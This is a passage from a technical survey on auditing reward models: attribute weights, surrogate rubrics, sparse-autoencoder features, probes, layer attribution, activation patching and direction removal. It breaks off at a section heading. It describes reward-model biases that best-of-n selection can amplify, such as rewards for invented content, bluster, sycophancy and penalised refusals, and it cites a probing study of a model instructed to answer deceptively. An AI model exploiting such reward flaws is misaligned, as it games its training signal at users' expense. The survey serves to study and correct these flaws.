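In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) applied the design directly to preferences. Their model predicts ten attributes, including honesty, safety and verbosity, and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. They trained the scorer and the weights together, with equal emphasis on attributes and preferences. The attribute labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which compared pairs of responses from UltraFeedback on each attribute.

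They mainly wanted to reduce the number of labels needed. For each attribute, the model predicts a range of plausible scores, and the training program uses this uncertainty to choose which labels to request next. Requesting the labels expected to be most informative improved the attribute scores faster than choosing at random, while accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

The study can't show whether joint training would cause leakage with real preferences, because Laguna and colleagues generated the preference labels as a linear combination of the ten attribute labels. This guaranteed that the list of attributes was complete and that a linear aggregator was suitable, which removed two of the main causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identified. GPT-4o also supplied the labels used to test the attribute scores. If its labels had a halo effect, a scorer that reproduced the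 effect would count as more accurate.

### Testing a score

The simplest test is to compare each score with human ratings of the same attribute. High agreement isn't enough, because a score with a halo can agree with ratings of every attribute. If an honesty score correlates at 0.6 with people's honesty ratings and 0.7 with their helpfulness ratings, it measures helpfulness better than honesty. Human ratings have halos too, so it helps to have different people rate each attribute.

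An auditor could also compare pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. For example, the auditor could take out an admission that a claim has no source and put in an invented citation. The honesty score should fall and the readability score should hardly move. If both fall equally, they probably reflect a general impression of the response.

The third test is to correct the scores and check the effect, as Parisini and colleagues did. With a fixed linear aggregator, the change in reward is always the weight times the correction, so the test should check whether the corrected scores predict people's choices better. Moreau and colleagues ran this test on four models. Only their own low-leakage model improved consistently as they corrected more concepts, and one of the others got worse.

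A correction can be right and still fail the test. In the earlier verbosity example, replacing the helpfulness score with true helpfulness would leave the negative weight on verbosity with nothing to cancel, so the reward would penalise length. Anyone who repairs a scorer also has to refit the weights.

Passing the correction test is weaker evidence than failing it. Parisini and colleagues note that a drop in accuracy after corrections always indicates leakage in these models, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Espinosa Zarlenga got an opaque network to respond well to corrections by assigning 22 of its internal numbers to concepts and training it with the extra term. Those numbers matched their concepts much less closely than the dedicated models' scores did (0.81 against 0.94, where 0.5 is chance).

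### Testing ArmoRM's heads

Wang and colleagues report how well ArmoRM's combined reward picks the better response, but this doesn't show that each of its 19 heads measures the attribute it is named for. Laguna and colleagues criticize ArmoRM for its lack of attribute-level evaluation, its overlapping attribute definitions, and its uneven spread of ratings across data sets.

Checking how often each head prefers the winning response in ordinary preference data can make an accurate head look inaccurate. In part of HH-RLHF, people chose the less harmful of two responses, often to a dangerous request. The winner may be a refusal and the loser a set of instructions, so an accurate helpfulness head would often favour the loser and could score below 50%. A head that rates whatever people prefer as more helpful, a strong halo effect, would do well on the same pairs.

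A fairer test would use responses that people have rated separately on each attribute, and select pairs with a large gap on one attribute and small gaps on the others. The ratings should come from outside the eight data sets used to train the heads, because a head may have learned the halo effect in the ratings that people or models gave those data sets.

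## Can attribute weights explain a reward model that was not built from named attributes?

The last layer of an ordinary reward model has thousands of weights (2,048 in one built on Google's Gemma-2B and 4,096 in one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). These weights multiply internal numbers called activations, which have no names. An auditor can still produce a readable table of weights in two ways. One is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the opaque model's outputs. The other is to search the activations, or the preference data, for patterns with a recognisable meaning and put the weights on those.

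### A surrogate in plain English

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, a method from OpenAI that searches for a written rubric. A fixed language model, the judge, reads the rubric and two responses and gives the probability that A is better than B. The best rubric is the one that minimises

E[ KL( P_RM(A preferred to B), P_judge(A preferred to B | rubric) ) ].

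KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart, so it penalises the wrong degree of confidence as well as the wrong winner. If the reward model gives A a 95% chance of winning and the judge gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.33, even though A is the favourite in both cases. The penalty is only 0.02 if the reward model gives A 55% and the judge gives it 45%, which makes B the judge's favourite.

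A second language model writes the candidate rubrics. ARGO measures how closely the judge matches the reward model with each rubric, then uses reinforcement learning to make the better rubrics more likely. It also includes earlier attempts in the next prompt.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models for two groups, one similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who know OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users ranks concrete output, such as code and lists, above accuracy. It describes such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and suggests that the model penalises refusing to guess. The expert rubric favours short refusals over invented details. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so taste alone doesn't explain the contrast. For a third reward model, which compares web pages, the rubrics ranked layout and typography above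 working features, and the model did prefer a good-looking page with broken buttons.

On new pairs from the ordinary users, rubrics trained to match the reward model reached about 76% accuracy, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. Elsewhere, they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If both figures use that definition, the comparison favours the rubrics that were trained to match the reward model.

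Some of the expert rubrics contain weights. Those from the middle of training give 30% to fulfilling the task, 20% to accuracy, 15% each to following instructions and conciseness, 10% to clarity, and 5% each to tone and safety. The 5% for safety is a default, because the rubric switches to a different profile on sensitive topics, much as ArmoRM's gates change with the prompt. Later rubrics agreed better with the reward model, but they dropped most of the percentages and left the judge to balance the criteria, so the most accurate surrogates have no weight table.

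Even where the percentages exist, they are instructions to a language model rather than coefficients, so the judge need not multiply a safety score by 0.05. To find the judge's actual weights, an auditor would have to collect its scores on each criterion and estimate the weights that best predict its verdicts from those scores.

### What imperfect agreement can hide

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 76% is about halfway between guessing and a perfect match. The 24% of pairs without agreement may be near-ties that hardly matter, or they may share an attribute that the rubric leaves out.

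A missing attribute can also spoil the weights of the attributes that are listed. Suppose an opaque reward model computes

R = −0.2 × correctness + 1.0 × confidence,

where both scores have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, because correct answers usually sound confident. An auditor who doesn't think of confidence fits a surrogate with correctness alone. The least-squares weight is the attribute's own weight plus the missing attribute's weight times the correlation: −0.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

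| Change in the response | Surrogate's prediction | Actual change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| correctness +1, confidence +0.8 (the usual combination) | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| correctness +1, confidence unchanged | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| correctness unchanged, confidence +1 | 0 | +1.0 |

The surrogate is right on average about ordinary responses, where the two attributes rise together. But it gives the wrong sign for an edit that fixes an error without changing the tone, and it can't show the reward for bluster at all. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this surrogate still picks the same winner as the reward model on 75% of pairs, close to ARGO's 76%. ARGO's agreement is therefore too low to rule out wrong signs in its rubrics, though it doesn't show that they have any.

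A longer list of attributes helps only if someone thinks to include the right one. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour the styles of particular language models, which few people would think to list alongside helpfulness and honesty.

Even near-perfect agreement between a surrogate and the reward model would not rule out a rare bias. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model repeatedly propose and refine guesses about what a reward model wrongly rewards. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. Suppose a flaw like this appears in 0.5% of responses and earns a large bonus. Only about 1% of random pairs have the flaw in one response but not the other, so a surrogate that ignores the flaw and is otherwise perfect agrees with the reward model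 at least 99% of the time. In best-of-64 sampling, however, 27% of prompts have at least one flawed candidate, so if the bonus outweighs everything else, the share of outputs with the flaw rises from 0.5% to 27%.

Two explanations can also predict a reward model equally well and differ in how often they identify what moves the reward. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to list the behaviours that earned one response a higher reward than another. They tested each listed behaviour by adding it to the losing response, which should raise the reward, and removing it from the winner, which should lower it. These are the results for one reward model:

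| Source of the explanations | Preferences predicted | Behaviours that passed both edits |
|---|---|---|
| older method with predefined attributes | 74.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer | 91.6% | 48.4% |

The first two rows have about the same prediction accuracy but very different results on the edits. In the last row, over 90% of predictions are correct, but more than half of the listed behaviours fail at least one edit. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some failures.

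### A reward built on discovered features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero, and then reconstructs the original activations from that list. Since only a few features can be active at once, training tends to produce features that each respond to one recognisable kind of text. For activations x, a common version computes

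z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b to make x̂ as close as possible to x.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM on top of such features. They trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle of a Llama-3 model, at the last token of each sentence, using about a billion tokens of web text. They then discarded the layers above it and attached a linear head to the features:

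R = Σ w_i z_i.

The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. As in a compositional preference model, the weights and scores reproduce the reward exactly, but here the features were named only after training. To name them, Zhang and colleagues ran the model on a separate preference data set, collected texts that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common.

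| GPT-4o's name for the feature | Weight | One of the texts that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| calculations and programming | +0.00080 | the end of a worked chemistry calculation |
| ethical considerations | +0.00071 | an offer to answer further questions |
| derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | a joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar |
| harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | advice to delete evidence of hacking |

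The signs of the weights look sensible, but the names fit some of the texts badly. An offer to answer further questions is a stock closing line with no ethical content, so part of the reward for "ethical considerations" may be for polite endings. GPT-4o nevertheless reported no clear deviations from the theme. Zhang and colleagues support the names with sample texts like these, which are weaker evidence than a test of whether someone who knows only the name can predict when the feature will be active.

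A feature can also predict the reward and still be given the wrong name. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on high-reward and low-reward pieces of reasoning. Its features separated the two groups well, but most of the separation came from whether the text had the form of a completed solution. An auditor who named such a feature "sound reasoning" would be mislabeling it.

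The meanings of SARM's features could also have drifted. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers beneath it to predict preferences, and nothing in that training rewards keeping each feature to one meaning. Leakage is therefore possible, as in the jointly trained scorers discussed earlier.

Using readable features did not reduce SARM's accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the largest version scored 73.6, against 71.8 for a strong conventional model nearly twice its size and 66.5 for ArmoRM. It scored slightly lower than the conventional model on factuality and safety, and much higher on prompts with several equally good answers. Replacing the pretrained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Zhang and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the model uses the structure of the features. The drop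 is good evidence that the features carry useful information, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4o named them correctly.

To test whether editing a weight could control the rewards, they took the feature whose activity was most strongly associated with the safer response in one data set, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose for the good responses to safety prompts and stayed about the same for everything else.

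The rise follows from the formula. Multiplying w_i by m changes a reward by (m − 1)w_i z_i, so the experiment shows where the feature is active, and Zhang and colleagues had chosen the feature because it was active on safe responses. The feature could track apologetic wording instead of safety and give the same result. Rescoring needless refusals of harmless requests would help distinguish these two explanations. The comparison group also mixed bad responses to safety prompts with responses to every other kind of prompt, so a rise among those bad responses could have gone unnoticed.

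SARM is also a new reward model, so its weights can't explain a model that a developer already uses. *SteerRM* (2026) raises this point about both SARM and a similar design, SparseRM. In *SparseRM* (2025), the selected features feed a small neural network instead of a linear head, so no feature has a single weight to read. For an existing model, an auditor can train an autoencoder on its activations without changing the model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies this method to a model with 7 billion parameters to find the features that moved its reward most.

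### Directions that nobody named

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, split up the activations without an autoencoder. For each of 550,000 labelled pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, the direction of greatest variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction serves as a separate reward head, and they call the result a decomposed reward model.

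A few choices from a new user set the weights. If L_i is the average loss of head i on those choices, its weight is

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

Unlike a regression weight, which measures what a head adds to the others, this measures how well the head predicts by itself, so it can't be negative or act as a suppressor.

The heads have no names, so Luo and colleagues looked for the one that scored highest in each benchmark category. On a Gemma reward model, one head scored highest of the top 100 on both humour (96%) and user-friendliness (80%), and another on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. Luck doesn't explain these scores, because the best of 100 heads choosing at random on 80 examples would score about 64%. But a high humour score shows only that a head tends to rate the funnier response higher, and that response may also be more informal or longer.

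Principal components need not match human concepts. If humour and creativity have equal variance and any positive correlation, the analysis returns their sum and their difference rather than either attribute alone. Each component's sign is also arbitrary, because a direction and its opposite explain the same variation. Luo and colleagues note that both directions have to be considered, and that they did not examine each of the thousands of heads by hand.

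Their baselines also show that heads can improve accuracy without being meaningful. With five choices per category to set the weights, the decomposed model reached 90.0% accuracy on the Gemma activations, against 71.4% for a conventional single head. A hundred random heads, weighted in the same way, reached 84.8%, achieving 72% of that improvement. On a Llama reward model, the better of two sets of random heads achieved about a third of the improvement.

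Starting with named attributes has the opposite drawback, because they can miss variation that unnamed directions would capture. Wojtowicz and colleagues captured 6% of the variation between chatbot responses with 15 named dimensions. That is only 14% of what the best 15 principal components would capture, so those components, which have no names, would cover about 43% of the variation.

### Attributes found in the preference data

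A language model can also propose the attributes after reading the data. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, took 1,000 preferred responses from each of the two data sets that Go and colleagues had used. GPT-4o compared each response with five others and proposed features that set it apart. After removing duplicates, Bravansky and colleagues selected the 50 features that best helped another language model reconstruct the texts. GPT-4 then scored responses on each feature from 1 to 10, and a linear regression supplied the weights. These are some of the largest, with the feature names paraphrased:

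| HH-RLHF feature | Weight | SHP feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| teaches the reader something | 0.283 | expresses surprise | 0.217 |
| suggests that someone has misunderstood | −0.215 | gives little detail or background | −0.172 |
| divides the text into clear sections | 0.206 | has greater length and detail | 0.170 |
| explains in detail, with examples | 0.197 | sounds playful | 0.159 |

Searching the data has the advantage of finding attributes that people would be unlikely to list as part of a good answer, such as surprise. The weights still need the same care as any others, because attributes can overlap. Giving little detail and having greater length and detail are close to opposites, so the preference for detail in SHP is split between two rows and is larger than either row shows.

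With 14 features, the automatic list predicted SHP preferences about as well as Go and colleagues' 14 handwritten attributes (65.8% against 65.9%), but did worse on HH-RLHF (65.5% against 68.9%). With 50 features, it did better than the handwritten attributes on SHP and nearly as well on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 scores each response from the feature's name, so the scores depend on how it interprets that name, which it may misinterpret, like any prompted scorer.

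The selection misses rare behaviour. Bravansky and colleagues dropped any feature present in fewer than 5% of the texts, so the flaw in the earlier example, which appeared in 0.5% of responses, could not have received a weight.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues check their feature names more thoroughly than the other studies do. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between numerical encodings of the two responses in each pair, with 32 features per data set and about four active per pair. GPT-5 named each feature from five pairs for which that feature had a large value. A smaller model then judged which response in each of 300 new pairs showed more of the named quality. The researchers kept a name only if these judgements correlated significantly with the feature's values.

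That test removes plainly wrong names, but with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would pass. Better evidence comes from one data set in which people had explained their choices in their own words. A language-model judge found that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features. Three outside researchers also rated all 47 of the features that predicted preferences as interpretable, but a name that is easy to understand can still be wrong.

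The weights come from a logistic regression that controls for length. On average across seven data sets, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also report finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that uses a language model to compress preference data into written principles.

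Movva and colleagues found a real case of an omitted attribute. In a data set called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. When they read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. Relevance was not in the regression, so the estimated effect of sustainability included the penalty for irrelevance. The annotators probably did not dislike environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels might penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

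On votes from LMArena, refusing a request lowered the predicted win rate by 31 points, often because voters chose a response with unsafe content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the relabeled data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores barely changed. The feature had evidently identified pairs in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, as its name implied.

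These weights describe people's choices, not a particular reward model. An auditor could build a surrogate for a reward model by fitting the same regression to the model's choices instead of people's, but the surrogate would still miss whatever the text encodings miss. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because text encodings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. If a reward model favours correct answers, a regression on these features would attribute that preference to features that tend to accompany correctness, such as clear formatting or a confident tone.

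## How do weight audits compare with probing and attribution inside the network?

An auditor who has a reward model's parameters can also examine the activations between the text and the reward. A probe tests whether the activations contain information about a property, such as honesty. Attribution divides a reward among the inputs or the parts of the network. Activation patching replaces one part's activations with those from another response and measures how the reward changes. Inside a large network these methods can give very different results, but at a linear aggregator attribution and patching only reproduce what the weights show.

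### What a probe can establish

To build a probe, a researcher runs texts labelled for some property through a network, records the activations, and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. If it predicts well on new texts, the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the rest of the network may never use that information. Suppose a network reduces a response to two numbers, a for correctness and b for formality, and the reward is 2a. A probe can predict formality perfectly from b, even though changing b never changes the reward.

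Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that a probe can recover information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy from one network trained on this version, against 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with. Reward models start from pretrained language models, so they too probably contain a lot of information that doesn't affect their rewards.

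Researchers often keep probes simple, because a complex probe may infer features that the network itself doesn't use (*Probing Classifiers*, 2021). They also train probes on random labels, which helps to detect a probe that merely memorises words (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). Neither precaution shows that the network uses the property being probed.

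Even when a network uses a property, the probe's weights can point to the wrong internal features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a language model instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They removed sparse autoencoder features and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Over five runs, removing features that ranked high both in the probe and in their influence on the answer flipped 10.5% of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only in the probe flipped 5.9%, and removing random features flipped 1.0%.

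An earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), probed four language models trained on feedback, rather than reward models. The models had at most about 2 billion parameters. The probes separated texts that the feedback favoured from texts it discouraged with at least 99.8% accuracy. But a language model with no feedback training might separate harmful texts from harmless ones just as well. In a harder test, the reward came from a dictionary that rates how positive each word is, and the probes' predictions had rank correlations of only 0.02 to 0.09 with those ratings. When Marks and colleagues switched off features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and did not change in another.

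ArmoRM's 19 heads are linear probes, since its developers fitted them to predict ratings from frozen activations. ArmoRM computes its reward from the heads' outputs, so an auditor knows that the reward can depend on them.

### Shapley shares of a linear reward

The Shapley method, used earlier to divide up explained variance, can also divide one response's reward among its attribute scores. An attribute's share is the change in expected reward from adding its score, averaged over every order in which the scores can be added.

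Let v(S) be the expected reward given the scores in a set S. If the aggregator is linear and the attributes are independent,

v(S) = Σ_{c in S} λ_c r_c + Σ_{c not in S} λ_c E[r_c].

Adding attribute j replaces its average score with its actual one, so the expected reward changes by λ_j (r_j − E[r_j]). This change is the same whichever scores are already in S, so averaging over the orders leaves it as it is:

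φ_j = λ_j (r_j − E[r_j]).

Each attribute's share is its weight times its score's distance from the average score for that attribute. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this result for linear models, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) includes a short proof. Standardised scores average zero, so each share equals the attribute's contribution, which is its weight times its score.

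When attributes are correlated, each one's share of the credit depends on how the analyst fills in the scores that haven't been added yet. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. The interventional version ignores correlations when filling in scores, so it still gives the formula above. The observational version fills in the values that usually accompany the known scores. This splits credit among correlated attributes and can give credit to one with a weight of zero. Suppose a reward equals standardised helpfulness, which has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and both are normally distributed. For a response one standard deviation longer than average, length gets an observational share of 0.3, although the aggregator never uses it.

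Chen, Janizek and colleagues found uses for both interventional and observational shares. For loan applicants, changing the features with the largest interventional shares lowered the predicted risk of default faster than changing those with the largest observational shares. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined a drug response, observational shares identified more of the 40 than interventional shares did. They conclude that the choice depends on whether someone wants to explain the model or the process that produced the data. An auditor checking a reward model's arithmetic wants the interventional shares, which can be computed directly from the weights and scores.

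Both versions still give a suppressor a nonzero share. For the long, poor response in the earlier verbosity example, the interventional shares are +1 for helpfulness and −1 for verbosity. If the scores are normally distributed, the observational shares are +0.25 and −0.25.

An auditor therefore learns nothing new from Shapley shares about how a linear aggregator uses the scores. The auditor still doesn't know what in the text produced each score, and has to look inside the scorer to find out.

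### Dividing a reward among layers

*reward-lens*, released by Mohammed Suhail B. Nadaf in April 2026, divides a reward among the layers of the network. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current reward models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to a running total. The reward head multiplies the total at the last token by a weight vector w, so

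R = w·h_embed + Σ_ℓ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b,

where h_embed is the token's starting representation, attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of the blocks in layer ℓ, and b is a constant. This has the same form as Σ λ_c r_c, with layers in place of attributes. The identity is exact if the total goes straight to the head. Real models first rescale it, and Nadaf leaves this step out of the shares, which makes the division slightly inexact.

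Nadaf applied the method to about 695 preference pairs with each of two open models, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that gives a single score. Both have 32 layers, which gives 64 blocks to compare. In each model, the last MLP was among the ten blocks with the largest shares in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. For ArmoRM, w is the plain average of the 19 heads, without the gates or the verbosity correction, so the results describe an average of the attribute scores rather than the reward ArmoRM gives.

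Nadaf then compared these shares with activation patching. For one pair in each category, the library ran the preferred response through the model 64 times, each time replacing one block's output with its output for the other response. These are the rank correlations between the size of a block's share and the size of its patching effect:

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
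| correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attribution shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units), but the largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). Nadaf concludes that attribution is useful for exploration but can't replace patching for causal claims.

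This is a small test by a single author. Three of the negative correlations are statistically significant across the 64 blocks, but that doesn't show that other pairs would give similar results. Computing time is one obstacle to a larger test. Patching took about 30 minutes per pair and attribution about 10 seconds, so patching all 695 pairs would take two weeks per model on the same chip.

### Why the rankings disagreed

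Attribution and patching should sometimes disagree, because attribution counts only what a block adds directly. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) notes that patching finds components that affect the output directly or indirectly. Suppose an early block detects an error and records it in a direction to which the reward head gives no weight. A later block reads the record and lowers the reward by 2. Attribution gives the early block a share of 0 and the later one a share of −2, but disabling either block raises the reward by 2.

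Nadaf also suggests that late MLPs have almost no patching effect because parallel paths compensate for them. That can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling step and the reward head come after it. Replacing its output at the last token should change the reward by roughly its share.

A more likely cause is that the library replaces activations only up to the length of the shorter response. If the dispreferred response is shorter, the last token of the preferred one keeps its original activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP then has no effect.

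The large effects of early blocks are also hard to interpret. The two responses usually have different words at the same position, so replacing the first MLP's output gives later layers a mixture of two texts. The resulting change of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward gap of 6.4 between the two responses in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The patch may have garbled the response instead of transferring the other response's lower quality.

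### Is patching the right standard?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) call activation patching the gold-standard causal test, but they describe it for matched inputs that differ in a controlled way, such as a swapped name. The two responses in a preference pair rarely match like that. A fairer test of attribution would use responses of equal length that differ in only a few words, and a patch that covers the last token.

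*reward-lens* includes a check that flags activations as unnatural if they are more than 2 units from normal ones, using a distance scaled by the normal activations' usual spread. But for a vector of 4,096 normally distributed activations, the typical distance is about 64, so this threshold would flag almost everything.

Even a well-matched patch can miss an important component. If two blocks supply the same information and either one is enough, replacing one has no effect. Patching in the other direction, from the preferred response into the dispreferred one, tests whether a block can raise the reward by itself. An auditor who wants to know whether the reward depends on honesty needs another test, because there may be no single block that corresponds to honesty.

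Patching every block is slow, so researchers often estimate the effect of patching each one by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the activation. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in this estimate comes from non-linear steps later in the network. A linear aggregator has no non-linear steps, so the estimate is exact for attribute scores. Replacing one response's honesty score with another's changes the reward by the weight times the difference between the scores. This is also the difference between the scores' contributions to the reward, so attribution and patching must agree about attribute scores.

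Nadaf's result illustrates, imperfectly, that a correct sum doesn't necessarily predict the effect of a change earlier in the computation. An auditor faces the same problem when an edit to the text changes several attribute scores at once. But layers aren't attributes, so the result doesn't show that an attribute weight misstates the effect of its score.

### Removing a bias from the activations

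Fein and colleagues intervened on properties such as length and hedging instead of layers. To find a direction for length, they averaged the final activations for long correct answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. If this direction is p and a response has activations h, they replace h with

h′ = h − (p·h) p.

With a linear reward head w, the new reward is

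w·h′ = w·h − (w·p)(p·h).

Here p·h acts as an attribute score and w·p as its weight. For such a model, removing the direction p is the same as setting one attribute's weight to zero, except that the attribute comes from contrasting examples instead of a named scorer.

The figures below show how often three of their five models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, before and after the removal:

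| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |

The two newer models became much better at recognising verbose correct answers. The older one dropped to about chance, which suggests that its high score had come from length alone. Adding a hedge to the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, and the same method reduced that average penalty to about zero. Results were mixed for position bias, a preference for answers at certain places in a list.

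Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly after the length removal, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. That gain came from the older model, since the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position simple biases because removing a few directions can reduce them. They class sycophancy and a preference for particular language models' styles as complex. When they removed a direction for agreeing with the user from AllenAI-Llama-8B, its agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics problems rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Its agreement with correct suggestions, on problems it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. No single weight on agreement can suit both cases, because agreement is useful when the user is right but harmful when the user is wrong.

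A second test of this distinction measures how well a linear classifier separates two groups of activations before and after one direction is removed (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For length, the score for AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 0.996 to 0.509. For sycophancy, the classifier had to separate agreement with wrong users from agreement with right ones, and it scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before the removal. Style fits the distinction less well. The classifier scored 0.66 to 0.85 before the removal and fell close to chance afterwards in four of the five models, much as it did for the simple biases. The labels therefore show which removals worked more reliably than they show how the network represents each bias.

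A direction can also represent something other than the concept it is named after. *reward-lens* extracts directions for six concepts in a similar way and measures how closely each aligns with Skywork's reward head. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet both align positively (0.261 and 0.245, where 1 is the maximum). The two directions probably share something else that raises the reward, much as a halo effect can raise several attribute scores together. The library also adds each direction to the activations and measures the change in reward, but this doesn't show whether the names are right, because the change per unit is about 2.9 times the alignment for all six concepts, as one would expect from adding a direction just before a linear head.

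The table below compares the methods. The times come from *reward-lens* and are for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute weights | How does the aggregator combine the scores? | Weights, plus scores for contributions | Almost none | Treating a weight as the effect of editing the text |
| Shapley shares of attribute scores | How far does each score move this reward from the average? | Weights, scores and their averages | Almost none for a linear aggregator | Crediting an unused attribute (observational version) |
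| Probe | Do the activations contain information about a property? | Activations and labelled texts | Labelling and a short training run | Assuming that the reward uses the information |
| Attribution to layers | How much does each block add directly to this reward? | All parameters | About 10 seconds per pair | Missing indirect effects |
| Activation patching | How does the reward change when one block's output changes? | All parameters and the ability to alter activations | About 30 minutes per pair for 64 blocks | Using mismatched responses or missing redundant blocks |
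| Removing a direction | What would the reward be without this direction? | Final activations, the reward head and contrasting texts | Often about 500 examples, plus tests for side effects | Removing useful information or misnaming the direction |

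## How do weight audits compare with editing the responses?

An auditor can test how a property of a response affects the reward by changing that property in many responses and scoring both versions of each. The average difference in reward estimates the property's total effect, including any effect through other attribute scores that change with it. The weights alone don't show this total. The auditor only needs to submit text and read the reward, so the test works even on a model whose parameters are secret. However, it is hard to change one property without changing others.

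### A negative weight with a positive effect

Suppose an aggregator computes

R = 0.6 × readability + 0.5 × helpfulness − 0.2 × formatting,

where the formatting score measures the use of lists and headings. An auditor takes four responses written as plain prose, turns each into a bulleted list, and scores them again:

| Response | Change in formatting | Change in readability | Change in helpfulness | Change in reward |
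|---|---|---|---|---|
| how-to guide | +1 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.70 |
| comparison of two phones | +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.38 |
| explanation of a law | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.10 |
| letter of condolence | +1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.70 |

The average effect is +0.12, although the weight on formatting is −0.2. The model rewards lists in three of the four cases, but someone who read only the weight would expect it to discourage them. The average also depends on which responses the auditor chose. An auditor who tested only letters of condolence would have found a large penalty.

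### Why one rewrite is not enough

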